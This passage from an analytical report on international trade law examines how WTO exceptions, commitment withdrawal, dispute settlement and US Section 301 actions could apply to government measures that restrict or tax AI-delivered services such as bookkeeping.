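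A poor country has a stronger case against alternatives such as income support and retraining. It may lack the money for income support and the colleges to train thousands of adults, and the appeals body recognises prohibitive cost as a reason to reject an alternative. Retraining would also fail if, as Chen fears, AI displaced people from most office jobs at once, because there would be few jobs to retrain them for. Even then, country B could argue for payments to displaced workers, and country A would have to explain why payments could not meet the threat.

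### Protecting workers as a moral aim

Chen proposes that the public-morals exception should cover measures that protect workers from being replaced by machines, as distinct from measures that protect industries from trade. Many people do think it is wrong for a company to replace its staff with software. Judging by a recent ruling, a panel would examine that claim closely.

In January 2026 a WTO panel ruled on American tax credits for clean energy in a case brought by China. South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether WTO rules could accommodate the new wave of industrial policy. Projects earned a bonus if all their structural steel and iron, and a set share of their manufactured parts, came from the United States. The United States argued that the bonus protected public morals against Chinese conduct, including forced labour,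 theft and unfair competition.

The panel accepted forced labour and theft as moral concerns, but not unfair competition. Galbraith and Wu (2026) explain in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* that the panel then found no moral purpose in the law. The text did not mention morals, and American officials had presented the bonus as industrial strategy. Projects that used Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and the bonus rules also excluded steel from allies that shared the American objections to forced labour. The defence therefore failed before the panel considered whether the bonus was necessary to protect morals.

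The case concerned goods, but panels use rulings on the GATT's general exceptions to interpret those in the GATS. Country A would have to build its moral aim into the law from the start. A cap on both foreign and domestic AI would be more closely tied to a moral concern about replacing people than the American bonus was to a concern about forced labour. Yet the cap would let AI prepare 300,000 filings a year, and it is hard to see why one more would be immoral. A moral defence would be more convincing for work in which people value human judgment for its own sake, such as deciding whether to take a child into care. A preference for domestic AI could hardly be defended on moral grounds, since a domestic system replaces accountants just as a foreign one does.

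### The security exception

Galbraith and Wu expect the ruling to push governments towards the security exceptions, under which panels defer more to the state. Article XIV *bis* of the GATS lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern services that supply armed forces, concern nuclear materials, or be taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause allows action to meet duties under the United Nations Charter. The article has no chapeau, so a state can discriminate openly between countries.

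Because of the words "which it considers", several governments argued that a panel may not review a security claim. *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, a 2019 panel ruling, was the first to address that argument. Russia had restricted road and rail shipments from Ukraine crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. It invoked the GATT's security exception, which has nearly the same wording as the one for services, and denied that the panel had jurisdiction. The United States, a third party, called the issue "non-justiciable". *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the ruling.

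The panel disagreed with both and reviewed Russia's claim in three steps:

1. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations and whether Russia had acted while it lasted.
2. It checked that Russia had identified its security interests in good faith and in enough detail.
3. It asked whether the restrictions could plausibly protect those interests.

Russia passed each step, partly because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict. Russia alone could then judge whether the restrictions were necessary.

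Most AI measures would fail the first step. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, the danger of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to military interests or a need to maintain law and order. Competition between domestic accountants and an AI company based in a friendly country is an economic matter. The panel also warned against relabelling trade interests as security interests. It cited the 1947 negotiations in support, where an American delegate said that an exception for any security measure "would permit anything under the sun".

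Later panels took a similar approach. In 2020, a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency that could justify keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible link between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations.

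The United States still maintains that the state alone should decide whether the security exception applies. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* notes that most other members, and every panel that has considered this view, have disagreed. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to adopt an official interpretation under which a panel would only record that a state had invoked the exception. Adopting it would require the votes of three-quarters of the members. If they agreed, country A could defeat country B's complaint just by declaring that bookkeeping is a security interest.

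Under the present rules, country A has more freedom to restrict AI services used by its army. It could keep foreign AI out of military logistics without showing an emergency, because that service helps to supply a military establishment. It would also have more freedom under the USMCA and the CPTPP, whose security exceptions are not limited to listed situations.

### What the controls on Anthropic's models show

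The American government has already treated advanced AI models as a security matter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The law and national security publication Lawfare described the episode in an October article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

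The controls in this episode restrained an American company, whereas market access and national treatment protect foreign suppliers that sell into a country. The episode therefore does not show that a state may keep foreign AI out, and the United States would not normally need Article XIV *bis* to defend the controls against a claim under those two promises. No panel has tested the security exception on an AI model. The nearest dispute concerns goods. China asked for consultations in 2022 over American export controls on semiconductors, which the United States justified on security grounds. Jaffe (2026) writes that the outcome could affect how willing both countries are to take part in the WTO.

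The controls do give importing countries a practical reason to keep a domestic alternative for hospitals or the power grid. Country A could point out that a business that depended on the two models lost them for 19 days because of a decision in Washington. But the risk of an interruption is not in itself an emergency in international relations, so country A would do better to subsidise a backup or buy one for its public bodies than to ban the foreign service.

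### The missing emergency brake

WTO rules let a state temporarily restrict imports of a product if they surge unexpectedly and seriously injure the domestic industry. The state does not have to show misconduct by the exporting country or a threat to public order. Services have no equivalent safeguard. Article X of the GATS only called for negotiations on one, with results due to take effect by the start of 1998. Until then, a state that showed an urgent need could give early notice that it would change a commitment. That interim rule has expired, and the negotiations have produced nothing to replace it. Yazdani (2012) described the talks as work in progress, and Chen reported in 2025 that there was still no agreement.

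Suppose that country A's imports of AI bookkeeping grew from 20,000 filings to 405,000 in two years. If imports of a good such as shoes grew that fast, country A could investigate and perhaps impose a temporary quota. Because bookkeeping is a service, country A has to keep its promise, withdraw the promise or find an exception.

Some scholars think members already have enough flexibility. Chen cites a 2004 article by Juan Marchetti and Petros Mavroidis, who point out that a state can leave sensitive sectors out of its schedule and regulate those it has opened. It can also use the general exceptions, restrict trade during a balance-of-payments crisis under Article XII, or protect the stability of its financial system.

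Chen replies that the financial provisions do not address unemployment, and that technological neutrality has weakened the freedom to withhold commitments. A state whose 1994 commitment covered all bookkeeping cannot exclude AI bookkeeping today. Chen also argues that members would not have agreed to negotiate a safeguard if the exceptions had made one unnecessary. This argument is weak, because members promised only to negotiate, and their failure to agree suggests that many saw no urgent need for a safeguard.

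As Chen says, the GATS offers no quick, temporary relief from a surge in imports, but governments have more options than Chen's account implies. Country A could require one qualified bookkeeper for every 50 clients, require accountants to sign filings prepared by AI, or buy only domestic AI for its ministries. Each measure would have a good chance of complying with the GATS.

Copying the goods safeguard could also fail to protect many workers, because it is designed to protect industries. Authorities must consider an industry's sales, output, productivity and profits as well as employment. If accounting firms in country A adopted AI, dismissed half their staff and earned more than before, the industry might not count as seriously injured.

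### How a state withdraws a commitment

A state that no longer wants to keep a promise can change its schedule under Article XXI. It needs no proof of a threat and no reason at all, but it has to follow a procedure:

1. Once the commitment has been in force for three years, the state may notify the services council that it intends to change or withdraw it. It must do so at least three months before the change.
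2. Any member that the change could affect may ask for compensation, usually in the form of new commitments in other sectors. The state must extend these to all WTO members.
3. If they cannot agree, an affected member may go to arbitration. If none does, the state may make the change.
4. After an arbitration, the state must provide the compensation the arbitrators call for before it changes its schedule. If it goes ahead without doing so, the members that took part may withdraw equivalent promises from that state alone.

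The United States tried to change a commitment this way after it lost *US–Gambling*. USTR said it wanted to comply without changing American law, and that the process began in November 2006. The government announced on 3 May 2007, in USTR's *Statement of Deputy United States Trade Representative John K. Veroneau* (2007), that it would "clarify" its commitment on recreational services. But a member that changes a commitment owes compensation, whatever it originally meant to promise.

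By 17 December 2007, the United States had settled with Canada, the European Union and Japan. According to USTR (2007), the United States promised to keep its markets open for warehousing, technical testing, research and development, and outbound international letters. Fierce Network's *US agrees compensation deals over online gambling* reports that the US government said this opened no new services to foreign competition, while European officials claimed real gains. Both could be right, because a binding promise to keep a market open gives foreign companies security even if they could already sell there.

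The Register's *US fails to reverse online gambling ban* (2007) reported that talks with Antigua, India, Macau and Costa Rica were still going on. For a withdrawing state, the main weakness of the procedure is that any one claimant can hold up the change by taking the matter to arbitration. The United States had satisfied three of the largest economies in the world, but each remaining claimant could still do this.

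Country A could use Article XXI to limit its bookkeeping commitment to work done by natural persons, rather than withdraw it entirely. Human bookkeepers abroad would keep their access, so fewer members would have a claim. Country B would still ask for compensation, and country A could offer firm commitments in sectors already open in practice, as the United States did.

A government would probably owe more compensation if it waited to withdraw a promise until the AI trade had grown. In the earlier example of seven companies, foreign companies sold $95 million of AI bookkeeping in country A. If they sold $500 million five years later, their governments would demand much more for the same change. A government that wants to stay free to restrict AI services therefore has a reason to withdraw its promise early, although that is when it knows least about whether it needs to.

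The Article XXI procedure is poorly suited to a general-purpose technology. Country A could add a horizontal limit that removed AI from all its commitments at once, but then every member that exports any AI-delivered service could claim compensation. Changing the schedule sector by sector would require dozens of separate negotiations. Either change would also not alter country A's promises in other trade agreements, such as the CPTPP.

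### Chen's AI safeguard

Chen wants WTO members to create a special safeguard for AI. It would cover goods, services and combinations of the two, and a state could use it in several sectors at once. Actual or potential job losses would be enough to justify it, and the state would not have to show that the surge was unforeseen. Developing countries would owe no compensation. To limit abuse, Chen suggests time limits, transparency and a threshold for job losses.

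Chen also wants the rules to treat AI that automates work differently from AI that assists workers. Members would adopt an official interpretation that the two are not "like" services, and would treat human and AI services as unlike where appropriate. Subsidy rules would restrict support for AI that displaces workers but allow support for retraining and for AI that assists workers. A new fund would help poorer countries adjust.

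The two main proposals would have different effects in country A. If human and AI bookkeeping did not count as "like" services, the 10% tax would almost certainly be lawful, but the 30% cap would still breach country A's market access commitment, which does not depend on likeness. Country A would need the safeguard to keep the cap.

AI that automates work is hard to distinguish from AI that assists workers. Suppose a firm has ten accountants and 500 clients, and an AI tool doubles the number of clients each accountant can serve. If the firm keeps 500 clients, five accountants lose their jobs, but if it cuts its prices and attracts 500 more, all ten stay. The tool's effect on jobs depends on the demand for bookkeeping. Chen concedes that making the distinction may sometimes be infeasible, and cites the economist Jason Furman, who considers it impractical to steer innovation towards AI that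 assists workers and would rather help workers adapt.

A threshold based on potential job losses would also be easy to meet. If AI affects 40% of jobs, almost any government could predict losses in almost any sector. A stricter test could require an actual fall in employment and evidence that foreign AI services caused much of it, but a state would then have to wait until some jobs had been lost.

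Governments could misuse both proposals to protect domestic companies. A ministry might decide that foreign systems automate work while domestic ones assist it. Chen's example of a useful subsidy supports call centres that use AI to help their staff, but only if the AI is domestic. Chen argues that such programmes may not preserve jobs without conditions, but requiring call centres to retain and retrain staff would protect jobs more directly than requiring them to use domestic software.

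A safeguard against imports might not help the workers. If country A suspended its commitment and shut out the 405,000 filings that foreign AI prepares, domestic AI companies could take over that work at a similar price, leaving the accountants no better off. Protecting workers from AI would require restricting domestic AI as well, which governments that hope to build an AI industry may be reluctant to do.

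Chen expects political resistance, particularly because countries that export AI and countries that import it want different things. An official interpretation would need the same three-quarters majority as the American proposal on security, and a new safeguard would require the kind of agreement that members have failed to reach since the 1990s.

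## How the rules are enforced

If country A keeps its 30% cap without a valid exception and does not withdraw its bookkeeping commitment, country B can complain to the WTO. A large trading partner can also use its own law to threaten country A's exports. The United States does this under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and has used it against digital services taxes, the existing taxes most similar to a tax on AI companies.

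### From consultations to retaliation

All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which oversees complaints. A case against the cap would go through these steps:

1. Country B asks country A for consultations. If they have not settled after 60 days, country B can request a panel.
2. The Dispute Settlement Body sets up the panel. Country A can block the first request but not the second.
3. The panel hears both sides and reports. The rules allow about nine months, but most panels take longer.
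4. Members adopt the report within 60 days, which makes it binding, unless one side appeals on a point of law.
5. If country A loses, it gets a "reasonable period" to change its law, normally no more than 15 months.
6. If it still has not complied, country B can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own obligations towards country A. Arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree.

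Members set up panels, adopt reports and authorise retaliation unless every member objects. A losing state cannot block a ruling alone, because Country B would also have to vote against its own case.

The remedy covers only harm after the deadline for compliance, so country A would owe nothing for the years its cap or tax was in force before then. Retaliation also may not exceed the harm, which arbitrators usually measure as lost trade. In the earlier example of seven companies, those from country B sold $80 million of AI bookkeeping a year in country A. If the 10% tax reduced those sales by a tenth, country B could retaliate by about $8 million a year.

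### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body should have seven members, and three of them hear each appeal. Appointments need consensus, so a single government can block them. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017. It complains that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own past rulings as binding and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. On 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a new appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020. About 130 governments have repeatedly but unsuccessfully proposed filling the seats.

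Losing states still have the right to appeal. Under the WTO's dispute rules, members may not adopt a panel report until any appeal is finished. If country A lost before the panel, it could appeal to a body with no members, and the report would never become binding. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, as did India in 2023 after losing one about tariffs on phones and other electronics.

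The United States has also weakened its own position as a complainant. If it won a panel ruling against a foreign tax on American AI, the other government too could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

Some governments have found ways around the WTO's lack of a working appeals body. A 2021 European Union law lets the bloc retaliate without WTO permission if it has won before a panel and the other side has blocked the ruling by appealing. A larger group uses the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. Its participants promise not to block rulings against one another in this way. Instead, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the appeal and aim to decide it within 90 days. Their award is binding, and the winner can ask the WTO for permission to retaliate if the loser ignores it.

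The arrangement covers more than 50 WTO members, counting the European Union's states separately. They include China, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or India. Its arbitrators issued their first award in 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. Two governments outside the arrangement can still agree to arbitrate a particular appeal, but a government that expects to lose has little reason to do so.

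Country B's prospects therefore depend on whether both countries belong to the arrangement. If country A stays out, it can escape an adverse ruling on its cap by appealing, which it cannot do if both are members.

Country B may also be able to use another treaty, the CPTPP. It has its own panels and no appeals, so a losing state cannot block a ruling by appealing. New Zealand won the first CPTPP ruling in 2023, over Canada's handling of dairy quotas. It then had to dispute whether Canada had complied, and the two countries settled in 2025.

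### Antigua's $21 million

Antigua and Barbuda went through the whole WTO dispute procedure while the Appellate Body was still working. It complained about American gambling laws in March 2003 and won on appeal in April 2005. A second panel found in March 2007 that the United States had not complied. Antigua then asked to suspend obligations worth $3.4 billion a year, and the United States replied that the harm was $500,000.

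In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. The figure was so low mainly because a majority of them counted only remote betting on horse races and left out the rest of the online betting market. The Appellate Body had found fault with the treatment of horse racing, so the majority assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only that part of the market to Antiguan companies.

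A complaining state should normally retaliate in the same sector, or at least under the same treaty. But Antigua has fewer than 100,000 people, and limits on American services would have hurt its own economy far more than America's. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend its obligations on intellectual property. Antigua could, for example, let local companies sell American films or software without paying the owners, up to the annual limit.

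Antigua got the final authorisation in January 2013, almost ten years after its complaint, and had still not used it years later. Selling $21 million of unlicensed copies a year is difficult in such a small market, and other countries could refuse to import them.

The same remedy can be more effective for a bigger economy. Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies in 2009 and prepared to suspend intellectual-property rights. The United States then agreed to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. A small country whose accountants or translators lost business to an unlawful foreign AI rule could expect a result closer to Antigua's.

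### How Section 301 works

Under Section 301, the US Trade Representative investigates the foreign measure, rules on it and chooses the response, subject to the president's direction. The foreign government can comment and negotiate, but no independent panel decides whether it has done anything wrong.

Under Section 301(b), the part that USTR uses most, USTR must find that the foreign measure is "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and that it burdens or restricts American commerce. The statute defines unreasonable measures as unfair and inequitable ones, even if they break no treaty. This makes Section 301 much broader than the GATS. For example, USTR could call a 50% tax on foreign AI legal advice unreasonable even though country A's GATS schedule allows it.

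Companies can petition USTR to open a case, or USTR can open one itself. USTR's list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, includes a petition over South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. Once a case is open, USTR requests consultations with the foreign government and normally has 12 months to decide. It also invites public comments. In two sets of investigations that began in March 2026, it asked commenters whether the foreign conduct met the legal test and what "tariff and nontariff actions" should follow, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

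The response can be a tariff on goods, a fee or restriction on services, or an agreement in which the foreign government changes its policy. A tariff can apply to goods unrelated to the measure, so a tax on software can lead to a tariff on handbags.

A case against Brazil followed the full timetable. USTR opened it on 15 July 2025 at the president's direction, and received more than 295 comments and testimony from over 30 witnesses. On 1 June 2026, it found several Brazilian policies unreasonable (USTR, 2026). It said some of them disadvantaged American payment companies by favouring a "national champion". USTR announced its action on 15 July, exactly a year after opening the case. A government that steered business towards a domestic AI provider could face a similar finding, even if WTO procurement rules allowed the preference.

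### France's digital services tax

France adopted a 3% tax in July 2019 on digital revenue from targeted advertising and from platforms that connect users, such as online marketplaces. It applies to companies with at least €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France. French politicians called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

USTR opened a case on 10 July 2019, before the tax became law. USTR's *Initiation of a Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax* (2019) cited statements by French officials as evidence that France expected the tax to target large American companies. It also noted that the tax applied retroactively from 1 January.

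In its report of 2 December 2019, less than five months after opening the case, USTR found that the tax discriminated against American companies. The thresholds covered the large American firms but excluded most French ones, and the tax applied to lines of business in which American firms led. USTR also called the tax unreasonable because it was retroactive, applied to revenue instead of profit, and covered companies with little presence in France.

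USTR first proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including cheese and sparkling wine. In July 2020 it chose 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of goods such as cosmetics and handbags. If imports had stayed the same, these tariffs would have raised $325 million a year, roughly as much as France was collecting from its tax. But USTR suspended the tariffs before anyone had to pay them, to allow time for international talks on taxing large companies.

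In June 2020 USTR opened cases on taxes adopted or being considered by ten more governments, including the European Union, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom (*Initiation of Section 301 Investigations of Digital Services Taxes*, 2020). In October 2021 the United States agreed with France, Austria, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom that they could keep their taxes until new international rules replaced them, and that it would drop its planned tariffs. The new rules have never taken effect, so France still collects the tax.

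### Canada's repeal

Canada's tax was also 3%, with the same worldwide revenue threshold of €750 million. It applied to digital revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million a year, starting with revenue from 2022, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered several years.

In August 2024 the United States requested consultations under the USMCA, arguing that Canada's tax discriminated against American companies. The dispute had still not reached a panel ten months later, when President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June 2025 and threatened new tariffs. In response, Canada announced two days later that it would repeal the tax, and no panel ever ruled on whether it was discriminatory.

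### The threats of 2026

In mid-June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax, Feng Difan (2026) reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai. On 26 June, he extended the threat to any country that taxes American companies' digital services, singling out European governments that he said were about to do so. The tariff would apply to "any and all Goods", according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026).

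The threat came a day after the European Union approved a trade deal with Washington that caps most American tariffs on EU exports at 15%. Trump wrote that the new tariff would override trade deals (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The EU's promise to lower its own tariffs therefore gave it little protection against tariffs over digital taxes.

Trump would have difficulty carrying out the threat "immediately", as he promised. The Supreme Court struck down his broadest tariffs in February, so he needs a statute that allows new ones. Section 301 has no maximum rate but normally requires an investigation, comments and findings. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which the president used against Canada in July, is quicker but limits tariffs to 50%.

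The next dispute began on 23 July, when the European Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's competition law for large platforms. A day later, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the European Union and predicted "a substantial TARIFF", according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. Members of Congress had just asked for a case against the European Union's digital rules, and in June the Washington think tank ITIF had outlined one to use if negotiations failed, in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

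It is unclear whether the investigation ever began. USTR publicised new cases against Vietnam in May and Germany in June, but its press releases from 24 July to 19 November do not announce this one. None of their headlines mentions a tariff over a digital services tax.

In November USTR proposed separate Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, including the European Union, for producing more manufactured goods than markets can absorb. The European Union's rate would be 15%, and comments are due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). This case is legally unrelated to digital taxes, so dropping a digital tax would not in itself end it.

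### Whether the threats cover AI

None of these cases or threats specifically targets foreign taxes on AI services. The French case was about advertising and marketplaces, the case against Brazil covers social media and payments, and the July announcement was about fines. France's tax would not normally apply to a subscription to AI bookkeeping, because the company sells its own service rather than connecting users with one another. It could apply to advertising that an AI company sells alongside its chatbot's answers.

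The June threat could cover AI, because Trump gave no definition that would exclude a tax on tokens from American models. A government planning a token tax should therefore expect the same threat.

In December 2025 USTR threatened to retaliate against European service companies over European digital rules and taxes, naming the French AI developer Mistral along with DHL, SAP and Spotify (Fortune, 2025). It added that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services" (The Jakarta Post, 2025). The United States could therefore respond to a European tax on American AI by charging a fee on European AI services.

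### Whether Section 301 tariffs break WTO law

There are two main arguments that the tariffs break WTO law. The first is that they violate the GATT, because they apply to only one country's goods and usually exceed the ceiling in the American tariff schedule. The second is based on Article 23 of the WTO's dispute rules, which forbids members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken WTO law and from retaliating without permission.

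The European Communities challenged the statute itself in 1998. The panel found that the statute's wording created a serious threat of a breach of Article 23, because it let USTR reach a decision before the WTO procedure had finished. The panel still accepted the statute because the United States had promised to base any finding about WTO rights on WTO rulings, but it warned that its conclusion would no longer hold if the United States abandoned that promise.

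In 2018 the United States used Section 301 to put tariffs on Chinese goods, in response to what it called theft and forced transfer of American technology. A WTO panel ruled in September 2020 that the tariffs breached most-favoured-nation treatment and the American tariff ceilings. It rejected the American defence that the tariffs protected public morals. The panel accepted that theft and unfair competition could be moral concerns, but found that the United States had not explained how tariffs on the products it chose would help protect public morals. The United States appealed a month later, but the Appellate Body had too few members to hear the appeal, so the ruling never became binding.

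More broadly, the United States argues that WTO rules do not cover much of what Section 301 targets. If USTR calls a policy unreasonable without finding a breach of WTO law, it arguably does not take over the WTO's role. This is a fair reply to the argument about Article 23, but it is weaker for digital services taxes because GATS national treatment covers discrimination against foreign services. It does not answer the argument about tariffs. A state that has promised to cap its tariff on handbags at 3% breaks that promise by charging 25%, whatever its reason, unless an exception applies.

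A fee on Mistral would raise the same problem under the GATS. If the United States charged French AI companies but not similar Canadian ones, it would breach the most-favoured-nation rule. France's side would have a strong case, but the United States could again block a final ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

### The two routes for an AI tax

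Suppose that country B is the United States and that country A is about to adopt its 10% tax on AI bookkeeping.

| | WTO complaint | Section 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Another member's government | USTR, on its own initiative, at the president's direction or after a petition |
| Who decides | An independent panel | USTR, subject to the president |
| What they must find | Usually a breach of a WTO obligation | An unreasonable or discriminatory measure that burdens American commerce |
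| Time | Over a year to a ruling, then up to 15 months to comply | Under five months to a finding against France; a year to action against Brazil |
| Possible cost | Retaliation equal to the trade lost, with nothing owed for the past | No fixed ceiling |
| How country A can resist | Defend the tax, or appeal into the void | Negotiate, or retaliate if its economy is large enough |

A US tariff can cost a country far more than WTO retaliation. At the WTO, country A risks retaliation of about $8 million a year. If it exports $4 billion of goods a year to the United States, a 100% tariff would put all of that trade at risk. A tariff threat can also work before USTR has opened a case, as Canada's repeal showed, because exporters start losing orders as soon as buyers expect a tariff.

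Taxing all bookkeeping at the same rate would weaken any finding of discrimination. But that would protect country A less than it would at the WTO, because USTR can still call the tax unreasonable and country A cannot appeal that judgment to a panel. Importers can sue in American courts, but in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld USTR's power to extend the tariffs on China.

A government's ability to resist trade threats depends mostly on how much it exports to the country making them. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States when it gave up its tax. France sends less than 10%, and it belongs to the European Union, which can respond with tariffs of its own. Since 2023 the EU has also had a law against economic coercion, under which it could restrict American services, including AI, if the United States used trade threats to make the EU or a member state change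 a policy.
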